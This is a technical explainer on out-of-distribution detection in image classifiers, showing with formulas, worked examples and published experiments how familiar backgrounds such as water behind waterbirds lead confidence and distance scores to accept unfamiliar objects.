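# Background shortcuts in image classifiers and out-of-distribution detection

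## Out-of-distribution detection, feature space and background cues

An image classifier assigns each photograph to one class from a list fixed before training. A network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds will therefore label a photograph of a boat as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting such images so that the system can withhold a label or refer the image to a person. In research on classifiers, an OOD image is usually one whose object belongs to none of the training classes, while an in-distribution (ID) image shows an object from one of them.

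Photographs of waterbirds mostly show them on water, so a network that learns to recognise waterbirds can learn features of the water too. An out-of-distribution detector that uses this network may accept a photograph of a boat as in-distribution because of the lake around it.

### From an image to class scores

Most classifiers work in two steps. A deep stack of layers turns the pixels of an image $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x)$. In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network common in this research, the vector has 512 entries. A final layer then turns the vector into one number per class. For class $c$ this layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, both learned in training, and it computes the logit

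$$f_c(x) = w_c^\top \phi(x) + b_c .$$

The class with the highest logit is the prediction. To get numbers that look like probabilities, positive and summing to one, the classifier passes the logits through the softmax function:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

Feature space is the space that contains the feature vectors $\phi(x)$. Each training image is a point in this space, and training moves the points of each class towards a region where that class's logit is high, so the classes tend to form clusters. Because the training objective rewards only correct labels, anything in the image that helps predict the label, including the background, can affect $\phi(x)$.

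An OOD detector adds a score and a threshold to the classifier. The score $S(x)$ is a single number, higher for images that resemble the training data. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the usual rule, which accepts $x$ as known if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. Builders typically choose $\lambda$ so that a high share of ID images, say 95%, passes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that this choice needs no OOD images, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which ones the detector will encounter. The choice sets the error rate on known images, about 5% here, but how many unfamiliar images the detector accepts depends entirely on the score.

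### Four scores

Two of the common scores use only the logits, and the name for them here is confidence scores. The older is the maximum softmax probability,

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x),$$

which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that correctly classified images tend to get a higher maximum probability than misclassified or OOD ones. They also warned against taking the number at face value. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average "confidence" was 91%. The score still separated most of the noise from the digits, because real digits scored higher yet.

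The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They define the energy of an image as $E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$ (leaving out a temperature parameter, which equals 1 here) and use its negative as the score:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} .$$

This is close to the largest logit when one logit dominates. The difference from softmax is easiest to see in a small case. Take one image with logits 8 and 2, and another with logits 4 and −2. The gap between the logits is 6 both times, so the maximum softmax probability is 0.998 both times. The energy scores are about 8 and 4. Softmax depends only on differences between logits and discards their overall level, whereas the energy score keeps it. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind: an ID photograph and an OOD picture of a house number got softmax scores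 of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Their algebraic account of the problem is short:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c f_c(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD images.

Sign conventions vary, which can cause errors. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of OOD detectors for classifying plant diseases, still compares these two scores, but it uses the energy itself as the OOD score, so a higher value means a less familiar image. In the formulas given here, a higher value always means a more familiar image.

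Distance scores go back one step, to the feature vectors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features scatter around their own class mean, pooled over all classes. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

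$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = -\min_c \,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it, so a displacement that is typical for the class adds little to the distance. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 1 in another. Moving 2 units from the mean then adds $(2/2)^2 = 1$ to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the first direction and $(2/1)^2 = 4$ in the second.

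The term "Mahalanobis score" can refer to different computations in different papers. Lee and colleagues perturb the input slightly before scoring it, and they combine scores from many layers using weights fitted on validation images. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use only the layer just before the logits and take the square root of the distance. The square root doesn't change the order of the images. The choice of layers affects results, and Zhang and Ranganath give it as one reason their numbers differ from those of Ming and colleagues.

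Behind the Mahalanobis score stands an assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space, with the same shape for every class. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test of normality on learned features, and the features failed it. Their own score needs no such assumption. It first scales every feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and stores the scaled vectors of all training images. For a new image it computes the distance to every stored vector, sorts the distances, and takes the $k$-th smallest:

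$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training image. A larger $k$ requires more training images to be nearby before an input is accepted, whereas with $k = 1$ a single stray one would be enough. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Once the network is trained, the score doesn't use class labels.

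All four scores remain standard baselines. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) test their method against each of them in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and the four differ in how well they detect out-of-distribution images with familiar backgrounds.

### Core features, background cues and shortcuts

The features that make a gull a waterbird belong to the gull itself. Ming and colleagues call such features invariant, and give a bird's colour and the shape of its beak and claws as examples. Zohrabi and colleagues call them core features, meaning those causally related to the label. A background cue is a feature of the scene that occurs with the class in the training data without defining it, such as open water behind the gull. Different papers call it an environmental, spurious or nuisance feature.

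A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label from such a cue. It works only as long as the cue and the class occur together. Ordinary training does not discourage shortcuts, because a correct prediction gets the same loss whichever features produced it.

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study classification errors rather than OOD detection. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and mallards, as "waterbird" and every other species as "landbird". Using pixel-level outlines drawn by annotators, they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. The water scenes came from the categories ocean and natural lake, and the land scenes came from bamboo forest and broadleaf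 forest.

In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a classifier can label about 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone. The images that fit this pattern are the majority groups, and the remaining 5% of each class are the minority groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

Sagawa and colleagues split the validation and test images of each class equally between the two backgrounds, so on these sets the same rule is right half the time, which is chance level for two classes. The validation set has 1,199 images and the test set has 5,794, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). The even split gives the rare groups enough images for a stable estimate. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this split depends on the dataset being artificial, and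 that someone who sets aside part of their own data for validation will normally get a set as unbalanced as the training data.

Because the images are composites, a researcher can turn the link between bird and background up or down. Ming and colleagues express its strength by a number $r$:

$$r = P(\text{water} \mid \text{waterbird}) = P(\text{land} \mid \text{landbird}).$$

At $r = 0.5$ the background carries no information about the class, and at $r = 1$ it would determine the class. Ming and colleagues train at $r = 0.5$, $0.7$ and $0.9$; the original dataset corresponds to $r = 0.95$.

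The scale of $r$ depends on the number of backgrounds. In a companion test with coloured digits, Ming and colleagues use four colours and tie each digit to two of them, with probability $r$ for each colour. The neutral value is then 0.25, and 0.45 is already a strong link, with nine digits in ten on one of their two typical colours. Values of $r$ can also be hard to compare within Waterbirds, because researchers can generate its images afresh. Zhang and Ranganath found their results sensitive to the random seed used to generate the images, so two papers that both report $r = 0.7$ may not have trained on the same data.

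### Spurious and non-spurious OOD images

An image can be unfamiliar because of its object, its background, or both. Ming and colleagues model an image as $x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$, where $z_{\text{inv}}$ represents the core features, $z_e$ the background, and $\tau$ the process that turns the two into pixels. The core features and the background can each be familiar or unfamiliar, which gives four cases.

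| | Background seen in training | Background not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Object from a training class** | gull on a lake: ID | gull in a kitchen: still a waterbird |
| **Object from no training class** | boat on a lake: spurious OOD | cat in a kitchen: non-spurious OOD |

The gull in the kitchen tests generalisation, and the classifier should label it correctly. The detector should flag only the images in the bottom row. A spurious OOD image shows an unfamiliar object on a background found in the training data, while in a non-spurious one both the object and the background are new. The word "spurious" describes the correlation in the training data, not the photograph, which may be an ordinary picture of a boat. Zhang and Ranganath call the same images "shared-nuisance" OOD, a clumsier but more exact term. Whether an image is spurious OOD depends on the training set. The boat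 on the lake would be non-spurious for a network trained only on images of kitchenware indoors.

Zhang and Ranganath argue that in practice, out-of-distribution inputs usually share backgrounds with in-distribution ones. A factory camera records defective and good products on the same factory floor, and its owners want to detect the defects, not good products in new surroundings. The argument is convincing for fixed cameras, but less so for photographs that users upload from anywhere.

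Both papers use the boat as an illustration, but their actual tests are simpler. For spurious OOD images on Waterbirds, Ming and colleagues use land and water scenes from Places, while Zhang and Ranganath label the OOD images in their version "no bird". For non-spurious OOD images, Ming and colleagues use three established datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

### AUROC and FPR95

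Nearly every result is reported using two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD image. It does not depend on a threshold. A perfect detector reaches 100% and a random one 50%. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

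Ten images with invented scores are enough to compute both.

| Image | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | ID | 9.1 |
| Landbird on land | ID | 8.4 |
| Waterbird on water | ID | 7.9 |
| Landbird on land | ID | 7.2 |
| Boat on water | spurious OOD | 6.8 |
| Landbird on water | ID | 6.0 |
| Hut in a forest | spurious OOD | 5.0 |
| Waterbird on land | ID | 4.1 |
| Cat indoors | non-spurious OOD | 3.2 |
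| House number | non-spurious OOD | 1.5 |

Six ID and four OOD images make 24 pairs. The boat scores below four of the six birds, the hut below five, and the cat and the house number below all six. So 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 21/24 = 87.5%.

For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the six birds, which means all six, since five would be only 83%. The threshold is therefore 4.1, the score of the waterbird on land. The boat and the hut both pass, so FPR95 is 2/4, or 50%. Without that waterbird, the threshold would rise to 6.0 and only the boat would pass. FPR95 would then fall to 25%, and the AUROC would rise from 87.5% to 95%. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring known images, which can easily include a bird on the "wrong" background.

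Neither number depends on how common OOD images are, but the proportion of false alarms among rejected images does. If 10 of every 1,000 images are unfamiliar and FPR95 is 50%, the detector wrongly rejects about 50 known images and catches about 5 unfamiliar ones, which is about ten false alarms for each correct detection.

Both numbers depend heavily on which OOD images are in the test. In the example, the AUROC is 9/12, or 75%, and the FPR95 is 100% if the boat and the hut are the only OOD images. If the cat and the house number are the only ones, the same detector with the same threshold has an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0%.

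## Why a familiar background moves an unfamiliar image towards a known class

A detector that rejects every image of a cat or a house number can still accept an image of a boat on a lake, because the lake changes the values the detector uses to compute its score. The classifier may rely on the background, so that water alone produces a high "waterbird" logit. Even if the classifier hardly uses the background, the feature vector may still contain information about it. A distance to a known class computed from the whole vector is then smaller for an image with a familiar background.

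It may seem odd that features carry information the classifier doesn't use, since training shapes them for the sake of the label. The final layer makes it possible. With two classes, the softmax probability depends on the features only through the difference between the two logits,

$$f_1(x) - f_2(x) = (w_1 - w_2)^\top \phi(x) + b_1 - b_2 ,$$

which is one direction out of 512 in ResNet-18. Moving $\phi(x)$ at right angles to $w_1 - w_2$ leaves both probabilities exactly where they were. The energy score depends on two directions, one per class, while the Mahalanobis distance depends on all 512. A network can therefore store the difference between a lake and a forest in directions that have almost no influence on its predictions, and a distance score will include those directions anyway.

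### An example with two features

Suppose a network reduces every image to two features. The core feature is positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and the background feature is positive for water and negative for land. In this illustrative example, waterbirds scatter around the mean (1, 3) and landbirds around (−1, −3), with the core feature first. The classes are equally common, and within each class the two features are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the Euclidean distance.

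For such a cloud of points, the squared distance from the mean follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Its 95th percentile is 5.99, so a detector that accepts every image within $\sqrt{5.99} \approx 2.45$ of a class mean accepts about 95% of the birds. The best classifier for these two clouds is linear. Its log-odds in favour of "waterbird" are $2\mu^\top\phi(x)$, where $\mu$ is the waterbird mean. Here they equal twice the core feature plus six times the background feature.

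A boat resembles neither kind of bird, so its core feature is 0. The table shows the boat's position on two backgrounds, then the result in a second network whose classes differ mainly in the core feature.

| Class means | Image | Features | Distance to nearest mean | Probability of predicted class | Distance detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (−1, −3) | Boat on water | (0, 3) | 1.00 | above 0.9999999 | accepts |
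| (1, 3) and (−1, −3) | Boat on a neutral background | (0, 0) | 3.16 | 0.50 | rejects |
| (3, 1) and (−3, −1) | Boat on water | (0, 1) | 3.00 | 0.88 | rejects |

The water background moves the boat image in the first network from well outside the threshold to a point closer to the waterbird mean than most waterbirds are. Both kinds of score fail there. The same boat on the same water stays outside the threshold in the second network.

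The boat's probability of 0.88 in the last row is low for a bird in this network. Birds' log-odds average 20 with a standard deviation of 6.3, so 95% of birds have log-odds above 9.6, which is a probability above 0.9999. A threshold set on ID images would therefore reject the boat by its softmax probability too, although an arbitrary cut-off of 0.8 would accept it. Setting the threshold on ID images doesn't help with the first network, because the boat's log-odds there are 18, close to the average bird's.

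Training would produce the first network because the background predicts the class better than the core feature does on the training data. The core feature alone gives the right class 84% of the time, the background alone 99.87%, and the two together 99.92%. A classifier that already uses the background therefore gains only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy by also learning about the bird.

The order in which a network learns features also matters. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on coloured digits and found that it learned the colour quickly at the start, while the digit became dominant only later. Their theory is that a network first learns the features that explain the most variance. It also predicts that computing each update from the full training set favours the shortcut, while using small random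 batches favours the core feature. In their experiments, smaller batches reduced the dependence on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. The theory makes the strong assumption that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each of the two features, and the work concerns classification rather than OOD detection. Still, it gives a reason to expect that two networks trained on the same data, at the same correlation strength, will differ in how much they use the background.

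### A proof that confident errors exist

Ming and colleagues put the dependence of the output on the background into a theorem. Their model has two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and $\eta$ is the probability that $y = 1$. Core and background features follow Gaussian distributions:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\ \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

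The data come from several environments, much like photographs from different regions. The core features have the same mean and variance in every environment, while the background mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ differ between environments.

Since the background changes, one might expect that a classifier which has to be optimal in every environment at once must ignore it. Lemma 2 in the paper shows that this is wrong. Assume that there are no more environments than background dimensions, and that the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. Then a vector $p$ of length one and a positive number $\beta$ exist such that

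$$\frac{p^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{for every environment } e .$$

A classifier can replace the whole background with the single number $p^\top z_e$, whose best weight is $2\beta$ in every environment. The condition on $p$ amounts to one linear equation per environment, with one unknown per background dimension. If the equations are independent and there are at least as many unknowns as equations, a solution exists, and dividing it by its length gives $p$.

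Suppose two environments have background means (1, 0) and (0, 2) and variances 1 and 4. The vector (1, 2) has an inner product of 1 with the first mean and 4 with the second, matching the variances. Scaled to length one, it becomes $p = (0.447, 0.894)$, with $\beta = 0.447$. The same shortcut works equally well in both environments, even though their background means have nothing in common. A training method that only requires the same optimal classifier in every environment therefore can't exclude the shortcut.

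Theorem 1 then adds an OOD image. Its background features are of the familiar kind, while its object features $z_{\text{out}}$ are at right angles to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, so the object provides no evidence for either class. The core term in the log-odds is zero and only the background remains:

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-2\beta\, p^\top z_e - \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)} .$$

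For any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, the equation has a solution, namely

$$p^\top z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)} .$$

Gaussian variables can take any value, so there is always some background that gives the image a confidence of 99%, or 99.99%. A classifier that used only the core features would assign this image a probability of 0.5 if the classes were equally common.

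The theorem establishes that such images exist but gives no estimate of how common they are. In the small case with equally common classes, a confidence of 99% requires $p^\top z_e = 5.14$. About 5% of class 1 backgrounds reach that value in the second environment, but only about one in a million does in the first. The theorem holds for both environments, and for any positive $\beta$, however small. It also concerns only the predicted probability. In the first environment, a background must lie 4.7 standard deviations from its mean to reach 5.14, and a distance detector could well reject the image for that reason.

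The theory and the experiments in the same paper also use different kinds of environment. In the theory, the two classes have different backgrounds in every environment, whereas in the Waterbirds experiments each environment is a single background, water or land, shared by all the birds in it. The lemma explains how a background cue can survive training in many environments, but it isn't a model of Waterbirds.

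More useful for judging real data is a condition that Ming and colleagues take over from earlier work on invariant classifiers. If the classes are equally common, a classifier that uses only the shortcut makes fewer errors than the best core-only classifier in every environment where

$$\sigma_e \beta > \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{inv}} \rVert}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}} .$$

The left side is the distance from the class mean to the decision boundary along the shortcut, in standard deviations, and the right side is the same distance along the core features. In the two-feature example, these values were 3 and 1.

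### One difference among many matching features

A classifier that mostly ignores the background avoids the problem just described, but distance scores can still fail because they add up differences over all directions in feature space. If an image of a boat matches waterbird images in every feature that describes the lake, each match makes it look more like an ID image, and the few features that differ have to outweigh these matches for the image to be detected as out-of-distribution.

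The effect is easy to calculate for a single class whose features follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. In this example, OOD images have the same distribution, except that its mean is shifted by 3 along one core feature. The threshold again accepts 95% of ID images. As before, this is an idealised case in which the mean and covariance are known exactly.

| Number of features | Distance threshold | OOD images rejected |
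|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 85% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 77% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 49% |
| 100 | 11.15 | 16% |
| 512 | 23.8 | 9% |

The displacement adds 9 to the average squared distance however many features there are, but the spread of squared distances grows with the number of features. The squared distance of an ID image averages $d$ in $d$ dimensions, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. In two dimensions the average is 2 and the threshold is 6.0, so an extra 9 usually puts an image over the threshold. In 100 dimensions the average is 100 and the threshold is 124.3, so an extra 9 is usually not enough. With 512 features, as in ResNet-18, the detector barely distinguishes the two groups, rejecting 9% of OOD images and 5% of ID images.

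A detector that measured distance along the core feature alone would reject 85% of the OOD images no matter how many other features there were, but building it would require knowing which feature is the core one.

The same sum explains why non-spurious OOD images are much easier to detect. Suppose an image differs by 3 in the core feature and, because its background is new, by half a standard deviation in each of the 99 others. Each background difference is too small to notice on its own, but together they add 24.75 to the squared distance, and the detector rejects just over two thirds of such images instead of 16%. A distance score can therefore do well on cats in kitchens mainly because the background is new.

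Real features differ from this picture in ways that change the size of the effect. Tests by Sun and colleagues showed that they aren't Gaussian, and a boat may differ from a waterbird in dozens of features or by far more than 3. The Mahalanobis distance is especially prone to dilution because its rescaling makes directions with little information about the object count as much as the most informative ones. Nearest-neighbour distances avoid the rescaling, but the features that vary most contribute most to them. If those features describe the scenery, the scenery determines which training images count as neighbours.

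### Background information in trained networks

Zhang and Ranganath distinguish two mechanisms by which detectors fail. Detectors that use confidence scores fail, they argue, because the classifier's output depends mainly on the background, or $f(x) \approx g(z)$, where $z$ is the background. An OOD image with a known background then gets nearly the same output as an ID image with that background. A non-spurious OOD image has an unknown background, which can produce a different output, so the same detector may still catch it.

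For distance scores, they infer from the results that the features contain information about the background. Detectors do worse on spurious OOD images than on non-spurious ones, whereas a detector whose features held no background information should do equally well on both, provided the objects in both are equally unlike the training classes. The usual tests don't meet this condition. In the Waterbirds test of Zhang and Ranganath, the spurious images are outdoor scenes and the non-spurious ones are house numbers, which differ from bird photographs in almost every way, so we can't tell from the gap alone how much of the difficulty comes from the shared background.

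Zhang and Ranganath also have direct evidence that doesn't depend on the proviso. They trained a separate model, a set of 100 decision trees, to predict the background of a Waterbirds image from its feature vector. At $r = 0.7$ it reached an AUROC of 92.1%. Knowing only the bird's class would give 70% at most, since only 70% of each class has its typical background, so the features contain a good deal of information about the background beyond what the class implies. After they reweighted the training images so that the background no longer helped predict the class, the AUROC was 92.3%, so the background was still as easy to predict from the features. On coloured digits, the AUROC for predicting the colour was above 99% with and without reweighting.

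Zhang and Ranganath qualify this explanation by conceding that if the features contain everything needed to tell ID from OOD images, perfect estimation of the ID density would detect the OOD images, whatever else the features contain. (If the network never learned a feature in which boats and waterbirds differ, no score computed from its features can help.) They attribute the harm to imperfect estimation. When ID and OOD images differ in only one dimension, a detector has to model that dimension well, and nobody knows beforehand which one it is. An error in any one dimension matters less when the images differ in many. Zhang and Ranganath also argue that adding background information to a representation raises the entropy of its distribution, which gives the detector more to model.

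Estimation error is surely a problem in practice, since a covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries and Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images from which to estimate them. But the detector in the dilution example has no estimation error and still misses 84% of OOD images in 100 dimensions. This is compatible with the concession, which assumes that ID and OOD images don't overlap in the core features. Without overlap, the true ID density is zero at every OOD image, so a detector with a perfect density estimate catches them all. The Gaussian distributions in the dilution example overlap everywhere. An OOD image that matches the training data in 99 features out of 100 often has a higher density than the 5% of ID images that the threshold rejects, so extra background features can do harm even when a detector models them perfectly.

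A plot by Ming and colleagues gives a rough view of such overlap in a trained network. It comes from their second task, in which a classifier separates grey hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The cue is gender instead of background. In the training set, 82.9% of the grey-haired people are men, and 82.9% of the others are women. The spurious OOD images show bald men, who have the cue but no hair to classify. In a two-dimensional projection of the features, the bald men lie between the two class clusters and partly overlap them, whereas images of house numbers form a separate group. Such projections distort distances, so the plot can suggest an overlap but not measure it. Unlike in the two-feature example, the familiar cue has not moved the bald men into the middle of the grey-haired cluster, and a score that took account of the gap between the classes could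 detect many of them.

### Experiments with weaker and stronger correlations

If reliance on the background causes the failures, they should get worse as background and class become more strongly correlated in the training data. Ming and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-18 and the energy score. They trained four networks at each correlation strength and measured FPR95 on land and water scenes without birds, and on three non-spurious sets: SVHN (house numbers), iSUN and LSUN (both photographs of other scenes). The table gives the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 in percent.

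| OOD images | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes (spurious) | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 74.4 ± 12.5 |
| iSUN (non-spurious) | 19.7 ± 10.7 | 43.2 ± 12.5 | 57.4 ± 15.5 |
| LSUN (non-spurious) | 22.6 ± 12.1 | 43.3 ± 16.7 | 52.7 ± 13.7 |
| SVHN (non-spurious) | 15.3 ± 5.1 | 25.5 ± 8.1 | 43.9 ± 23.8 |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation makes detection severely worse. The Waterbirds results for spurious images are weaker evidence for this than the wording suggests. The mean rises by 14.5 points from $r = 0.5$ to $r = 0.9$, but hardly changes between $r = 0.7$ and $r = 0.9$. Each mean comes from four runs with a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, so its standard error is about 6 points. If the runs are independent, the difference between two means has a standard error of about 9 points. A 95% confidence interval for the increase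 from $r = 0.5$ to $r = 0.9$ is then about −7 to 36 points, so the data are compatible with a large effect or none.

The difference between spurious and non-spurious images is much clearer. At $r = 0.5$ the average FPR95 over the three non-spurious sets is 19%, against 60% for the spurious images, and at $r = 0.7$ it is 37% against 74%. Run-to-run noise can't plausibly account for gaps of this size. At $r = 0.5$ the background doesn't predict the class in the training set, yet the detector still accepts more than half of the empty scenes. Correlation between background and class therefore can't be the whole cause. The rest may be explained by features that encode the scene even though the classification task doesn't require it.

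The correlation most clearly affected the non-spurious images, whose average FPR95 rose from 19% to 51%. A shared background can't explain this, because these images don't share one with the ID images. The cause may lie with the ID images themselves. A waterbird on land gives a background-dependent classifier conflicting evidence, which can lower the image's energy score, and FPR95 is sensitive to the lowest-scoring ID images. The iSUN results fit this explanation. AUROC was 91.9% at $r = 0.5$ and 91.8% at $r = 0.7$, while FPR95 more than doubled, as one would expect if the scores of a minority of bird images had dropped and the rest had not changed. Scores broken down by group would settle the question, but the published results are averages.

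To show that the background was responsible for the spurious errors, Ming and colleagues checked which class the network assigned to the images. It classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. On CelebA, it classified 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired. These results are good evidence that the output depends on the cue, but they are a weaker measure of how strongly it does. The network has to assign one of two classes, so in an image with no bird, even a slight influence from the water can decide the result. A boat in the picture might favour the other class.

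The two companion tasks clarify some of what Waterbirds leaves uncertain. With coloured digits, FPR95 on unfamiliar digits in familiar colours rose from 5.4% at the neutral setting of $r = 0.25$ to 13.5% at $r = 0.35$ and 30.5% at $r = 0.45$. The standard deviations were about 2 points at the two lower settings and 10 at the highest, so the trend is well above the noise. The CelebA results show almost nothing about the trend, because Ming and colleagues could vary the correlation only between 0.7 and about 0.8 without running short of images. FPR95 on bald men was 70.2% and 71.3% at those two settings, a difference well within the noise. The results do confirm the gap between kinds of OOD image, since FPR95 on the non-spurious sets was between 6% and 19% at the stronger correlation.

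Zhang and Ranganath repeated the experiment closely enough to check its result. They used the same three sources of images, but with a blond-hair task for CelebA and only two colours for the digits. They averaged over five training seeds and compared the maximum softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance at the last feature layer. As $r$ increased, the maximum softmax probability got worse at detecting spurious OOD images on all three datasets, and its AUROC sometimes fell to chance or below. The energy score and two other confidence scores followed the same pattern. The Mahalanobis distance's performance changed little with $r$ but was poor throughout, and on Waterbirds it was worse than that of the maximum softmax probability even when the correlation was strong.

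Two separate mechanisms would explain this pattern. The more strongly the background correlates with the class, the more the classifier tends to rely on it, which affects confidence scores. The features encode the background however strong the correlation is, which affects distance scores. With the Waterbirds networks, the same distance score reached an AUROC of 98 to 99% on images of house numbers, so it could detect unfamiliar images when the background was also unfamiliar.

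The accuracies in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments show that classifiers can depend on a shortcut much more in one task than in another. In their digit task, the label agrees with the digit for only 75% of images, so colour is the better predictor at $r = 0.9$. The network's accuracy on a balanced test set was 48.9% at that setting, about what it would get using colour alone. On Waterbirds, accuracy on balanced data fell only from 93.1% at $r = 0.7$ to 89.4% at $r = 0.9$. Those networks clearly used the bird as well as the background, but their confidence scores still became less reliable. Someone who judges a detector by its classifier's accuracy, even on a balanced test set, could miss this problem.

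The standard deviations above may also leave out variation from the seed used to generate the Waterbirds images. Ming and colleagues, and later Zhang and Ranganath, generated a separate version of the dataset for each correlation strength, so comparing two values of $r$ also meant comparing two random pairings of birds and scenes. Training four networks on one version of the data measures only the variation due to training. The two groups' results for the energy score at $r = 0.7$ still agreed well, with an AUROC of 82.1% in Zhang and Ranganath's run and 81.0% in the original, each with a standard error of about 2 points.

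Together, the experiments support the direction of the effect on confidence scores, with most of the evidence coming from the coloured digits and the replication. They don't establish how much the effect changes with $r$, for example in points of FPR95, and they cover only small convolutional networks on two-class tasks. A better estimate would require generating several datasets at each correlation strength and training several networks on each dataset.

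## Measuring how much a classifier depends on the background

Test accuracy does not measure how much a classifier depends on the background. The test set is usually a random part of the same collection as the training set, so the background predicts the class equally well in both. If the Waterbirds test set had the same composition as the training set, a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

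Even on the balanced test set, average accuracy hides how poorly a classifier does on its worst group. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), which studies background swaps as training data, reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 93.6% of the test images correctly, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four groups. Without the minority groups in the training set, the two figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. This drop could not have been measured on a test set that also lacked those groups.

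Ordinary test sets are also inadequate for evaluating OOD detection because every image in them shows an object from a known class. No accuracy computed on them measures how the classifier responds to a picture of a lake with no bird.

### Swapping backgrounds

For a classifier of everyday objects, the quickest check is ImageNet-9. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built it from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They merged 370 of these classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and kept 450 test images for each. They cut out the objects and made several variants of the test set. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two ResNet-50 networks on the main variants. One network was trained on all of ImageNet, the other only on its photographs of the nine broad classes.

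| Variant | What the image shows | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged photograph | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Only-BG-T | background only, with a strip of it repeated over the object | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Mixed-Same | object on a background from the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Mixed-Rand | object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
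| Background gap | Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The background gap is the accuracy lost when the background stops indicating the class. Two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy on the original photographs had very different gaps, one more than twice the other. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it.

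The gap compares two sets of pasted images, Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, to separate the effect of the background's class from the effects of pasting. The ImageNet network loses 13.9 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, even though the background still fits the class. Rough edges, badly cut objects and the loss of the object's own surroundings can all contribute to that loss. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the originals would attribute 19.9 points to the background's class instead of 6.0.

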